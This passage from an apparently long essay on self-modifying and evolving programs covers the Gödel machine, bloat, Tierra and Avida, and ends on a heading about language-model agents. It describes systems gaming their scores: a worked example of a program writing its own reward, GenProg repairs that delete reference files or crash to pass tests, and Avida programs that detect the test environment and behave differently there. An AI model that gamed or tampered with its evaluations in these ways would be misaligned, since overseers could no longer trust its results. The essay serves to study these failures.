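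Schmidhuber and colleagues did not claim that the method finds the best possible program or improves at any particular speed. In a random environment, it has no sound basis for keeping any change. They also acknowledged that a program could pass the test by never changing itself.

In one application, they combined the test with Levin search, a method that tries many short programs and gives more time to the more likely ones. After each success, their program used Minsky's formula to raise the probability of every instruction in the solution. Each instruction had a separate probability at each location, as in Friedberg's machine. They acknowledged that these changes could sometimes do harm, and they used the test to undo the harmful ones. They reported dramatic reductions in search time over a series of increasingly complex mazes.

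### When the program can write its own reward

Schmidhuber and colleagues assumed that reward came from the environment. The test fails if the program can write the total itself.

Suppose the change at step 80 makes the program stop doing its task and instead add one point to its total at every step. By step 100 the total is 35. The average per step is now 1.0 since step 80, 0.675 since step 60, and 0.35 since the start. The averages rise from the oldest starting point to the newest, so the test keeps the change.

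The test would even undo a repair. Suppose another change at step 100 blocks the false points, and the program goes back to earning 0.30 per step through real work. By step 120 the total is 41. The average since the repair is 0.30, but the average since step 80 is 26 points over 40 steps, or 0.65, so the test removes the repair and restores the version that adds points to its own total.

The arithmetic is correct throughout, as it may have been when Eurisko rated H59. The designer has to keep the reward total and the saved versions outside the part of the program that changes. The timing of the test matters too, because Schmidhuber and colleagues let the program learn when to run it. A harmful change could remain indefinitely if it also delayed every later test.

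### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber proposed a stricter approach in a 2003 report, *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to express statements about a formal system within the system itself.

According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its original software and whatever its designers know about the environment. The designers also give it a utility function, a formula for what it should achieve, such as the largest expected total of future reward. A proof searcher goes through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a program that would increase the expected utility by rewriting the machine.

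Beating the present code is not enough. In simplified form, the machine has to prove that

utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can replace any of its code, including the proof searcher, if it can prove that this is best. It might find a better rewrite if it kept searching, so the proof must also show that waiting would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore called each rewrite globally optimal.

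Such a machine would have avoided Eurisko's mistake of replacing `EQUAL` with `EQ` because the two usually agree. Before making the replacement, it would have had to prove that the change was worthwhile, including the effect of any cases where the two disagreed. The success-story algorithm would have had to run the damaged version to find out.

The proof doesn't show that the utility function is what the designers wanted. If they define utility as the number in a register, like the one that counted wins for Omohundro's chess robot, and the machine's code can write to that register, the machine may find a short proof that it should fill the register with the largest possible number. The proof would be valid and the rewrite optimal by the stated measure. The goal of maximising future reward has the same weakness if the axioms define reward as whatever appears in a memory location the machine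 can change.

The guarantee also requires the axioms to describe the hardware correctly. Before programmers fixed Interlisp-D, an accurate description of how `EQUAL` was supposed to work would have given the wrong speed for comparing identical objects. A proof based on it could have justified a change that slowed the real program. A faulty memory chip could cause a worse failure by altering the code after the machine had proved it correct.

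Some useful changes may be impossible to prove useful from the axioms. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* claims that if the machine has no provably useful and globally optimal way to rewrite itself, "then humans will not find one either." That is true if people must also supply a proof. But programmers often adopt changes without one because they work in tests, and may find some of these unprovable improvements that way.

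Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, largely because its designers would need a formal description of the computer and of enough of its environment to prove what a change would do over the machine's whole future. Even a small text editor has users whose behaviour nobody can fully describe in axioms.

The search for proofs could also take far too long. The machine may use a form of Levin search, whose running time grows at the best possible rate as problems get larger, apart from a constant factor that can be enormous. If the program that generates the proof has 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 equally likely ones, its probability is one in 10²⁰, and the search would take roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that program. At a billion steps a second, this is about 3,000 years even if the program runs in a single step. Better initial guesses would shorten the search, but someone would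 have to supply them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that borrows the name, tests its changes on programming tasks instead of proving that they help.

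## Genetic programs that resist change or cheat their tests

Genetic programming needs no proof that a change will help, because it runs every changed program and breeds from the ones that score well. It scores each program as a whole, so it doesn't have to divide credit among the instructions, as Friedberg's learner tried to do. But selection keeps anything that helps a program leave copies, whether or not it helps the program do the task.

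### One generation

Suppose the task is to find a formula that turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 4 and 9. The computer starts with a thousand random formulas and runs each on the four inputs. The formula `(+ x x)` gives 0, 2, 4 and 6, so its answers are off by a total of 4. `(* 3 x)` gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, which is also off by 4. Most of the others do worse.

The computer then picks parents, giving better programs more chances. In the simplest scheme, a program with twice the average fitness gets an average of two places in the next generation. Many of the chosen programs go through recombination, or crossover, in which two programs swap pieces of code. If the two formulas above swap the `3` for the first `x`, the children are `(+ 3 x)`, which is off by 10, and `(* x x)`, which is right every time. Mutation adds a few random changes, and the new programs replace the old ones.

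Recombination rarely works so well. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, from the mid-1990s, Nordin and Banzhaf counted its effects in an early generation of one of their runs. The most common result by far was a much worse score, and the second most common was no change.

### Code that does nothing

Evolved programs tend to grow long and fill up with code that has no effect, such as `(NOT (NOT X))` or a branch that runs only if 2 is less than 1. Researchers call this growth bloat. Nordin and Banzhaf explained it as protection, because a swap that lands in idle code does no damage.

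They put this into a formula. Let *f* be a program's fitness, *C*ₐ its total length and *C*ₑ the length of the part that does something. Let *p*꜀ be the probability that the program goes through recombination, and *p*_d the probability that a swap in the working part makes the program worse. Its effective fitness is

*f*ₑ = *f* × (1 − *p*꜀ × *p*_d × *C*ₑ / *C*ₐ).

To estimate a program's share of the next generation, multiply its present share by *f*ₑ and divide by the population's average fitness. The part in brackets is a survival factor, the proportion of the program's copies that recombination leaves undamaged. Here are four programs with a recombination probability of 0.9 and a 0.8 chance of damage:

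| Program | Fitness | Working / total instructions | Survival factor | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 20 / 40 | 0.64 | 64 |
| Padded | 100 | 20 / 200 | 0.928 | 92.8 |
| Padded but worse at the task | 70 | 20 / 200 | 0.928 | 65 |
| Half its working code replaced by idle code | 80 | 10 / 40 | 0.82 | 65.6 |

The padded program does the same work as the short one but leaves 45% more undamaged copies per generation. Over ten generations, its numbers would grow about 41 times as much. A padded program that scores only 70 still leaves slightly more undamaged copies than the short one, and so does the program in the last row, which has lost half its working code and a fifth of its fitness. Nordin and Banzhaf pointed out that this kind of trade-off is usually undesirable, since the population can end up with a worse solution that is harder to break.

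The experiment used 2,000 programs for a simple simulated processor. The programs had to reproduce ten values of a polynomial with large constants. Recombination swapped only whole instructions, so the children always ran. To measure the working part of a program, the researchers replaced one instruction at a time with an instruction that does nothing and checked whether any of the ten answers changed.

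This removal test can make useless instructions look useful, which is the opposite of the mistake it makes with interchangeable rules. If one instruction adds 1 and another subtracts it, removing either changes the answer, so both look useful although together they do nothing. Nordin and Banzhaf found that such pairs were rare and that instructions that individually did nothing soon replaced them.

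For the first seven generations, scores improved quickly and program lengths changed little. Then the working part of each program began to shrink. Finally, total length grew exponentially while the working part stayed short and the average score kept improving. After about generation 15, harmful recombinations became less common, as the formula predicts. In longer runs, the programs kept growing without limit.

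Nordin and Banzhaf tried the obvious remedy, subtracting points for length. A moderate, constant penalty eliminated the idle code, but the population never reached the best solution. They recommended changing the penalty during the run, for instance by increasing it towards the end.

### Another explanation of bloat

Length and protection rose together in this experiment, but that doesn't prove protection caused the growth. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, gave a different explanation, based on a standard task in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail. For any given behaviour, there are far more long programs than short ones. Once a population has stopped finding improvements, most of the changed programs that survive score the same as their parents, and most programs with that score are long.

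The number of correct programs rises very quickly with length. Suppose a task needs three instructions in a fixed order, and ten other kinds of instruction do nothing wherever they appear. Only one correct program has no idle instructions, but 40 have one and 5.6 million have five. A search with no preference for short programs will therefore mostly find long ones.

A related paper, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1998), studied simulated ants that evolved by mutation without recombination, and compared runs with and without selection for fitness. It attributed the growth to selection. Bloat therefore doesn't require recombination, but protection could still explain it, because idle code can absorb mutations too. The comparison between runs doesn't separate the two explanations either, because both require selection. Without selection for fitness, damage to a program doesn't affect its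 chances of reproducing.

A sharper test would make every change alter working code, however long the program was. Padding would then offer no protection, so if programs still grew, Langdon and Poli's explanation would have to account for the growth. Both causes may well operate in ordinary runs.

### Programs that make their own children

In all these experiments, fixed code carried out the recombination and mutation, so a program could at most become harder to damage. Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, had the programs carry out their own reproduction, an approach he called autoconstructive evolution. In *Towards Practical Autoconstructive Evolution*, Spector (2010) describes algorithms for reproduction and variation that are part of the evolving programs and so evolve together with the code that solves the problem. He hoped that evolution would eventually design better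 methods of variation than people could.

Under this arrangement, a program can gain complete protection in a single step. A program that copies itself exactly has a survival factor of 1. If all the other programs are equally fit but have a factor of 0.64, the copies of one exact copier in a population of 1,000 will make up half the population after about 16 generations. Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016) explain in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* that evolution then ends, since the copies can produce only more copies.

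The researchers banned exact copies rather than mutating them from outside, because outside mutation would have left programs with no need to evolve variation of their own. Pushpop, Spector's system from the early 2000s, already had this rule. It collected a possible child from a program each time it ran the program on a test case. Pushpop could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2. Its programs could also use one another's code while working on the task, which often made their solutions hard to understand.

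A ban on exact copies is easy to satisfy without producing useful variation. A program could copy itself and add one instruction that does nothing, and its children could do the same. Spector's group later extended the ban to other unhelpful kinds of copying, and their 2016 system, AutoDoG, has a stricter test. Before a new program can join the population, it has to produce several temporary children, using itself as the other parent. The children must differ from the program and from each other, and they can't all differ from the program by the same amount, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. If the program fails, AutoDoG tests a random one in its place, and if that fails too, it adds an empty one.

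Even this test checks only that the children differ, not that the differences are useful. A program that inserted a random number of do-nothing instructions into its children could probably pass. Spector and colleagues also wanted descendants to vary in *how* they varied their own offspring, but they acknowledged that the test did not guarantee this.

Spector and colleagues tried AutoDoG on a small programming exercise, which was to print a piece of text with every space replaced by a line break and count the characters that weren't spaces. It succeeded in roughly 5–10% of runs. No earlier autoconstructive system had solved such a hard problem, but the best previous work with conventional genetic programming had succeeded about half the time. The researchers did not know which of AutoDoG's several new features had helped.

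There is less evidence that the methods of reproduction evolved. It comes from one successful AutoDoG run and one ordinary run, and Spector and colleagues call these data anecdotal. In the ordinary run, the distance between parent and child stayed below about 200 edits. In the AutoDoG run, half the distances were below 20, but some reached nearly 2,500, and the distances formed clusters that seemed to correspond to separate methods of reproduction.

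The line that produced the solution began in generation 91 with a random program, which AutoDoG had inserted because another program had failed the diversity test. The solution's ancestor therefore came from AutoDoG's fixed rules, and the evolving methods of reproduction improved on it. In slides, Spector (2017) described autoconstruction as like genetic programming, "but harder and less successful!", though possibly with greater potential.

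### Scoring the rules of variation

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University used two separate populations in his meta-genetic programming. One consists of programs that try to solve the problem, and the other consists of operators, pieces of code that take two parent programs and return a child. The operators also evolve, so each needs a score.

*Meta-Genetic Programming* (Edmonds, 2001) used 600 programs and 200 operators. The programs had to work out whether an odd number of four inputs were true, using only AND, OR and NOT. Ten simple, fixed operators bred the 200 operators. Edmonds scored each operator by the average ratio of the child's fitness to its parents' fitness, so a score of 1 meant no average change in fitness.

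Under this rule, do-nothing operators quickly took over. Most operators that changed a program made it worse on average, so an operator that returned one parent untouched beat them with a score of about 1. An operator that makes 99 children 2% worse than their parents and one child 50% better averages 0.985, so it scores lower than copying, although copying can never find anything new. Edmonds had to discount the do-nothing operators heavily to keep the others from dying out.

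Edmonds had already seen that short-term averages could mislead. In a preliminary trial with 200 random operators, 59 just copied a parent. Those that worked like ordinary recombination lowered fitness by about 2% on average but preserved the population's variety well. Many of the others destroyed that variety, which caused the first attempts at the whole method to fail. Edmonds removed the instructions responsible from the operators' language before running the main experiment.

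He then made 14 runs with evolving operators and 14 with ordinary genetic programming. The best run with evolving operators found a perfect solution after 36 generations and 28,800 evaluations, including those of the operators. The best ordinary run took 93 generations and 55,800 evaluations. These figures cover only the best run of each kind, so they show little about a typical run. The runs with evolving operators also improved quickly and then stopped improving, while the ordinary runs kept improving slowly.

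The method was also fragile. When Edmonds limited the depth of the programs, progress stopped as soon as they reached the limit, after about 30 generations. By then the population had settled on combinations of instructions that in effect copied a parent, even though he penalized copying.

Edmonds's score also doesn't measure effects beyond the child, though an operator's main effect may come later. For example, an operator might add 160 idle instructions to the short program in the table above. The child would have the same fitness as its parent, so his rule would treat the operator as if it had only copied the parent. But if Nordin and Banzhaf are right, that child will leave 45% more undamaged copies than its parent would have. A good operator can also go unrewarded if its changes improve fitness only in combination with later ones.

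In autoconstructive evolution, each program contains its own method of reproduction. The method survives only if the program's descendants do, so nobody has to calculate its share of the credit. But this feedback is late and noisy. A high-scoring program is chosen as a parent however bad it is at making children, and a mediocre reproduction method can spread because it belongs to a program that solves problems well.

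Hayek also rewarded delayed results, by giving each creator a share of its creations' profits. Edmonds suggested that something like Holland's bucket brigade might work if a single population of operators bred itself, but he did not test this.

### GenProg's repairs

Westley Weimer, then at the University of Virginia, and three colleagues introduced GenProg in their 2009 paper *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*. The system uses genetic programming to fix bugs in existing software and doesn't need a formal specification. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg then evolves variants of the program by deleting, copying and rearranging its existing code until one passes every test.

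GenProg searches for edits to a separate, faulty program, so neither program changes its own code. The score gaming described below happens without self-modification, although a program that edited itself and kept whatever passed its tests could find the same loopholes.

Weimer (2013) told several of these stories in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In one, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program. Their tests checked that the output was in sorted order, but not that it contained the same items as the input. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order.

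In another case, a bug in the small web server nullhttpd let outsiders attack it through POST requests, which send data to a server. GenProg stopped the attack by removing the POST feature. The five ordinary tests still passed because none of them used POST. When the researchers added a sixth test that did, GenProg produced a good repair.

In a third case, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers called `trusted-output.txt`. GenProg's repair deleted that file and printed nothing, and the comparison apparently treated two missing outputs as a match. This is evaluation tampering, and more tests of the same kind would not have prevented it, because one repair could delete all their reference files.

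The most obscure loophole was in the tests for the programming language PHP. When a program ends on Unix, the system packs the reason into a single number, with an ordinary error code in the upper part and the signal from a crash in the lower part. A test script that reads only the upper part gets zero after a crash, and zero normally means success. Weimer said that PHP's testing code and GenProg's unpacked this number differently, so GenProg evolved a version that crashed every time and passed. This version gamed the evaluator by exploiting a mistake in it, but did not tamper with it.

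GenProg also produced programs that slept forever, which defeated a check that detected infinite loops by measuring processor use. Others killed the process that had started them, or used so much memory that Linux sometimes shut down GenProg itself. One set of programs sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the developers were using, warned them about spam.

Weimer recommended checking each test to see whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. For example, a test that fails a program only for printing a certain bad word will pass a program that prints nothing.

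These stories are first-hand, since Weimer helped build GenProg. He also co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such accounts. But his slides include no logs or counts of each kind of repair GenProg made.

### Checking the patches again

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the reported patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

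Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even for the inputs in the tests they had supposedly passed. Qi and colleagues traced this to errors in the software that evaluated the patches. Weimer's PHP story shows how such an error can turn a failure into a pass. The overwhelming majority of the patches were incorrect, and each amounted to a single change that deleted some of the program's functionality. Some introduced new security holes.

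Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only delete code. Kali found at least as many correct patches as each of the older systems. This is stronger evidence than the stories about sorting and web servers because it covers a whole set of published results and includes a comparison. It suggests that, on these bugs, GenProg's more elaborate search did little more than find code to remove.

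GenProg's developers accept that tests describe only part of what a program should do. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that some program can always pass the tests and still fail the full task. Nordin and Banzhaf had given a small example, a formula that squares any number below 4, and so gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 right, but returns 0 for everything else.

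However, Le Goues and colleagues argue that a deletion can sometimes be good enough. In one experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in a web server's copy of PHP but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. They checked the repair against past traffic, including 12,000 requests to PHP pages. The share of these requests whose results differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The repair was acceptable only for traffic like this, because a site that used the missing feature would have had different results.

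Le Goues and colleagues also cite measurements in which about 30% of random changes to source code did no observable harm. Lenat had thought that almost any random change to a large program would cause an error. Part of the difference may come from how closely the program is checked. A change counts as harmless in these measurements if the program's observed behaviour stays acceptable, so a fault in code that nobody runs goes unnoticed.

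## Self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, agreed with Lenat that random changes ruin almost any ordinary program, so he designed a machine language whose programs could survive them. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs did nothing but copy themselves. Within a few million steps, some programs were using other programs' code to copy themselves.

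### Memory, time and death in Tierra

Tierra ran as a simulation on ordinary machines because Ray feared that self-copying code written in a real computer's language might evolve into a virus. Inside the simulation, the programs were only data and posed no more threat than the text in a word processor.

Tierra's programs shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A program could write only to its own block and to a second block it had reserved for its copy, but could read or run code anywhere. A scheduler called the slicer gave each program short turns on the processor. Equal turns favoured short programs, which needed fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could cancel this advantage by making each turn proportional to the program's length.

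When memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and a program usually moved up a place when one of its instructions caused an error, so programs that caused many errors tended to be removed early.

Variation came from three kinds of error. One bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, and one bit somewhere in memory flipped for every 10,000 instructions they ran. Instructions also occasionally gave slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one.

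Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, and none of them contained a number, so a flipped bit always turned one valid instruction into another. Each jump was followed by a short pattern built from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, 0 and 1, instead of the exact address used in most machine languages. The computer then searched in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump followed by `0 0 0 1` went to `1 1 1 0`. The search usually ran for 200 to 400 instructions and could end inside another program.

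This design worked on the first attempt, so Ray didn't know which of its features were essential, as he acknowledged in a companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

### A parasite one bit away

Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction ancestor, by hand. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory of that size. It then called its copying routine, which copied one instruction at a time, and gave the finished copy a processor of its own. The first copy took 839 steps and each later one took 813. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs had filled the memory to the reaper's threshold.

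The pattern `1 1 0 0` marked the start of the copying routine, and `1 1 1 0` marked the end of the program. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turned the first pattern into the second. A program with this error found an end marker in the middle of its code and calculated its length as 45 instructions. It copied only those instructions, so the new program had no copying routine.

The short program had no copy routine but still contained the call to one. If a complete program lay within the search limit, the call found that program's routine and ran it, making the short program a parasite. The parasite used its own turns on the processor, so its host lost nothing directly. The parasite also had 35 fewer instructions to copy, which saved 350 steps at the ancestor's rate of ten steps per instruction.

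This parasite was likely to appear early. The ancestor's 80 instructions contained 400 bits. At one flip per 1,000 instructions copied, each copy had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing this particular error. Each copy took 813 steps, so the error would occur about once every 4 million steps, or once every 10 million at the lowest copying error rate Ray used. Random flips elsewhere in memory would have shortened the wait. Ray reported that parasites typically emerged within the first few million steps.

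The parasites could not replace their hosts completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine to call, and each failed attempt moved the parasite up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

### From resistance to cheating

Ray described a series of programs that evolved in response to one another:

| Program | Instructions | What it used to copy itself |
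|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Its own code and processor |
| First parasite | 45 | A host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Its own code and processor |
| Later parasite | 51 | Copying routines, including those of resistant hosts |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Its own code, and the processors of parasites |
| Cooperator | 61 | Matching code in a neighbour |
| Cheat | 27 | Processors passing between cooperators |

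The whole sequence took about a billion steps. The larger computers Ray used for long runs executed about a million steps a minute, so they would have needed about 17 hours.

To test the resistant hosts, Ray put one 45-instruction parasite between two of them. The parasite made some copies but soon died out, whereas it survived indefinitely in the same test with ancestors. Ray did not explain how the resistance worked. The resistance failed against one of the 51-instruction parasites, in which seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

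The hyperparasite differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite called the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine jumped into the hyperparasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop measured the hyperparasite again and stored its location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyperparasite.

The hyperparasite did this without writing to the parasite's memory, which Tierra would have prevented. The parasite's processor was running the hyperparasite's code, and that code was free to change the processor's stored values. H59 had also benefited from other rules' work, but by changing the records of that work.

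Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which cooperation evolved. After making a copy, a cooperator jumped to a pattern at its end instead of its beginning. If a similar program sat just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour, and the processor ran on into the start of the cooperator. Without such a neighbour, the cooperator could not copy itself. Ray thought this arrangement spread because it allowed shorter programs, partly by cutting the patterns from four instructions to three. Programs known as cheats lay between cooperators and captured processors passing from one to the next.

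Parasites also affected how many kinds of host survived. Ray started one run with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. This was a single comparison, but he had turned mutation off in both runs, so new hosts could not account for the difference.

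Lehman and colleagues report that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. "Innovation was the surprising thing," Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine.

### Survival was the only score

Tierra had no score apart from survival and copying, and its designer set no target beyond these, so none of these programs gamed a score in the strict sense. A parasite that left many descendants was succeeding by that standard, even though it couldn't copy itself alone.

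Ray measured efficiency by counting the steps a program needed to copy itself, but he used this count only to compare runs, not to select programs. When he gave short programs an advantage, the programs became much more efficient. One run produced a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions.

An adaptation can make a program less efficient but help it survive, as happened in a run of 15 billion steps. One program's loop copied three instructions at a time, a trick human programmers also use, and took 18 steps to do so. That is six steps per instruction, compared with ten for the ancestor. It would have been five, but the program spent three steps of each loop compensating for another adaptation, which doubled its share of processor time. This second adaptation made the program less efficient by Ray's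 count but let it copy itself faster. If Ray had been breeding programs for efficiency, he might well have called the extra processor time cheating.

When applying Cariani's work on emergence to Tierra, Ray cited Cariani's warning that devices that evolve their own standards of success would not be useful for human purposes, because their standards might diverge from ours.

Tierra's populations could still damage themselves. In long runs where length gave no direct advantage or disadvantage, programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually replaced programs of about 80. Two populations then evolved programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions and died out. In one of them, the last few programs that could make copies were producing sterile ones.

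Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted" because he had not lowered the mutation rate as they grew. With one flip per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, a copy of an 80-instruction program has 0.03 to 0.08 errors on average, and a copy of a 1,000-instruction program has 0.4 to 1. Padding protects programs less here than in Nordin and Banzhaf's experiment, where it absorbed a program's single swap, because each added instruction is another chance for an error. Ray's software also saved every new program that had produced an identical copy of itself, so he could restart from a stored version.

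Ray set Tierra's error rates himself. Lehman and colleagues mention experiments in which programs could evolve their own mutation rate, and the rate evolved to zero, much as copying took over among Edmonds's operators. The problem disappeared when selection depended less on short-term improvement.

### Rewards in Avida

Ray also wanted to evolve useful software. He proposed inserting pieces of an application into Tierra's programs and giving them processor time in proportion to how well the inserted code worked. Selection would then depend on both how well a program copied itself and how well it met a designer's target.

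Avida, which Tierra inspired, used rewards of this kind. Zimmer (2005) describes in Discover magazine how the physicist Chris Adami, then at Caltech, gave numbers to self-copying programs in the late 1990s and sped up the copying of any that processed them in a useful way. A program got a small reward for reading a number and repeating it, a larger one for reading two numbers, and a still larger one for adding them. Within six months, the programs were reliably evolving addition, sometimes by methods Adami found baffling.

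In a later experiment, the most valuable task was to compare two numbers bit by bit and record which bits matched. The shortest program the computer scientist Charles Ofria could write for this had 19 lines. Programs that could do it evolved in 23 of 50 runs, but none evolved when the researchers removed the rewards for simpler tasks. Minsky had likewise argued that a machine needs credit for subgoals.

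Even with these rewards, progress was not always steady. Lehman and colleagues report that some ancestors of the successful programs had harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness, and that later mutations built on them. Schmidhuber's success-story test would probably have undone such a mutation if it had run before the later one appeared.

Ofria also repeated the experiment with limited rewards. Each task had a limited supply of numbers, so different programs specialised in different tasks. All the runs produced the comparison, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected that having several kinds of program gave evolution more chances to succeed, but the results couldn't separate this from the other effects of scarcity.

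### Ofria's test for faster copying

Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was studying how programs evolve under high mutation rates. A family of programs could succeed either by performing tasks, which earned it faster copying, or by becoming robust, so that mutations harmed it less. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop copying speeds from improving.

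According to the fullest account, by Lehman and colleagues, Avida paused each time a mutation occurred and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. It eliminated mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population.

Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving every mutant the same input numbers in the test. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those numbers. In the main population, where the numbers varied, they copied quickly.

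A mutation could have made a program stop whenever it read the test's numbers, so that it scored zero and passed. If those numbers rarely occurred in the main population, the mutant would have copied itself there almost as often as before. A descendant that gained a mutation for faster copying would also have scored zero in the test and passed. The family could then have kept improving while the filter removed every improvement in other families.

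The filter may even have preserved this behaviour. If Avida measured parents in the same test, a parent that stopped there would also have scored zero. Any mutant that no longer stopped would then have looked faster than its parent, and Avida would have removed it.

As a first countermeasure, Ofria drew the test's numbers at random from the same distribution used in the main population, so that a program could no longer recognise the test from its inputs. This helped, but speeds kept rising because the programs had begun performing the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

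A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test by not performing the task during it. Mutants that passed then copied themselves faster in the main population. If a task doubled a program's speed, performing it half the time would still raise the program's average speed by 50%. Avida tested programs only after a mutation, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed were not tested again.

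Repeated tests would have reduced the gain from this strategy without eliminating it. A program that performed the task half the time would have about a 3% chance of getting through five independent tests. One that performed it a tenth of the time would have a 59% chance, but its speed would rise by only 10%.

The second countermeasure worked. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and, during the experiment, eliminated any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors, so results in a separate test no longer mattered. Comparing programs with their ancestors, not just their parents, would also have caught a series of small improvements.

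This was score gaming, because the programs passed a test for slow copying and then copied quickly. It was not evaluation tampering, because they never changed the test or its records. The test was outside their control, like Lenat's protected meta-level, but this did not help because the programs behaved differently when they were not being tested. Holland's free riders similarly benefited from the rules of the bucket brigade without changing them.

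### How much the stories prove

Ofria was telling a version of this story years before the 2018 collection. In 2005, Zimmer wrote that Ofria had tried the experiment "not long ago". But both accounts depend on Ofria, and the 2018 account gives no code, number of runs or measured copying rates. It is good evidence that test-detecting programs can evolve, but it doesn't show whether they appeared in one run or in most.

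The collection as a whole has the same strength and weakness. Its organisers asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Its 32 stories cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission is a co-author. The people who did the experiments could therefore correct the details, which makes the stories more reliable than the versions that circulated by word of mouth.

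Lehman and colleagues sometimes make a stronger claim, for example that the stories show how "common and widespread" such surprises are. Ninety submissions could come from a few hundred experiments or from hundreds of thousands, and the organisers chose those that made the best stories. Counting cases in published papers would give too low a rate, because researchers usually fix the fault and report only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often they are surprised.

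The collection is more persuasive when unrelated systems fail in similar ways. In one experiment, small neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so some networks scored well by reversing their last result and ignoring most of what they sensed. Randomising the order solved the problem. As in Ofria's first test, the researchers had overlooked a pattern that made the test easier to pass.

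In another story of successive repairs, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Neither case involved programs that copied or modified themselves, so the failures did not depend on Avida's method of reproduction.

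Reviewers of a paper on Avida noticed that the populations fell into two groups, one with programs of about 50 instructions and the other with programs about twice as long. The standard copying loop copied one instruction and then checked whether it had reached the end of the program. A mutation had added a second copying instruction, so the loop copied two instructions before each check. If a program had an odd number of instructions, the loop could pass the end without stopping and copy the whole program again.

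### Copying from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers usually started with a program that could already copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes earlier work in which John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, found self-copying Lisp programs by random search and then evolved them further.

*Computational Life* (2024), by researchers at Google and the University of Chicago, starts with random programs that cannot copy themselves. The programs can modify one another, whereas in Tierra only the program itself could write to its own memory. The researchers set no explicit measure of fitness, but self-copying programs tended to arise across the simple programming languages and machine instruction sets they tried. This happened even without random background mutations, because the programs' changes to themselves and one another supplied enough variation.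 More complex behaviour continued to emerge after the first self-copying programs appeared.

Ray had already seen a hint of this in Tierra. Once a population was complex enough, evolution continued even without random errors, because parasites copied inexactly and moved pieces of code between programs. In both systems, modification alone could start or sustain competition to make copies, although nobody had rewarded copying.

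A follow-up, *BFF* (2026), credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out how quickly self-copying programs turn up at random. This raises the question Minsky asked about Friedberg's machine, whether the method does better than blind search. If random draws find a short copier just as quickly, its appearance is little evidence that interaction and self-modification helped produce it, though they could still explain what evolves afterwards.

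## Language-model agents that change how they are scored

A language model reads a program, and often a log of how the program did on its last tasks, before writing an edit with a stated purpose. Its edits can still change the records that determine a score, as H59's did. Ren and colleagues argue that modern agents, like Eurisko, still need a reliable way to judge their own changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

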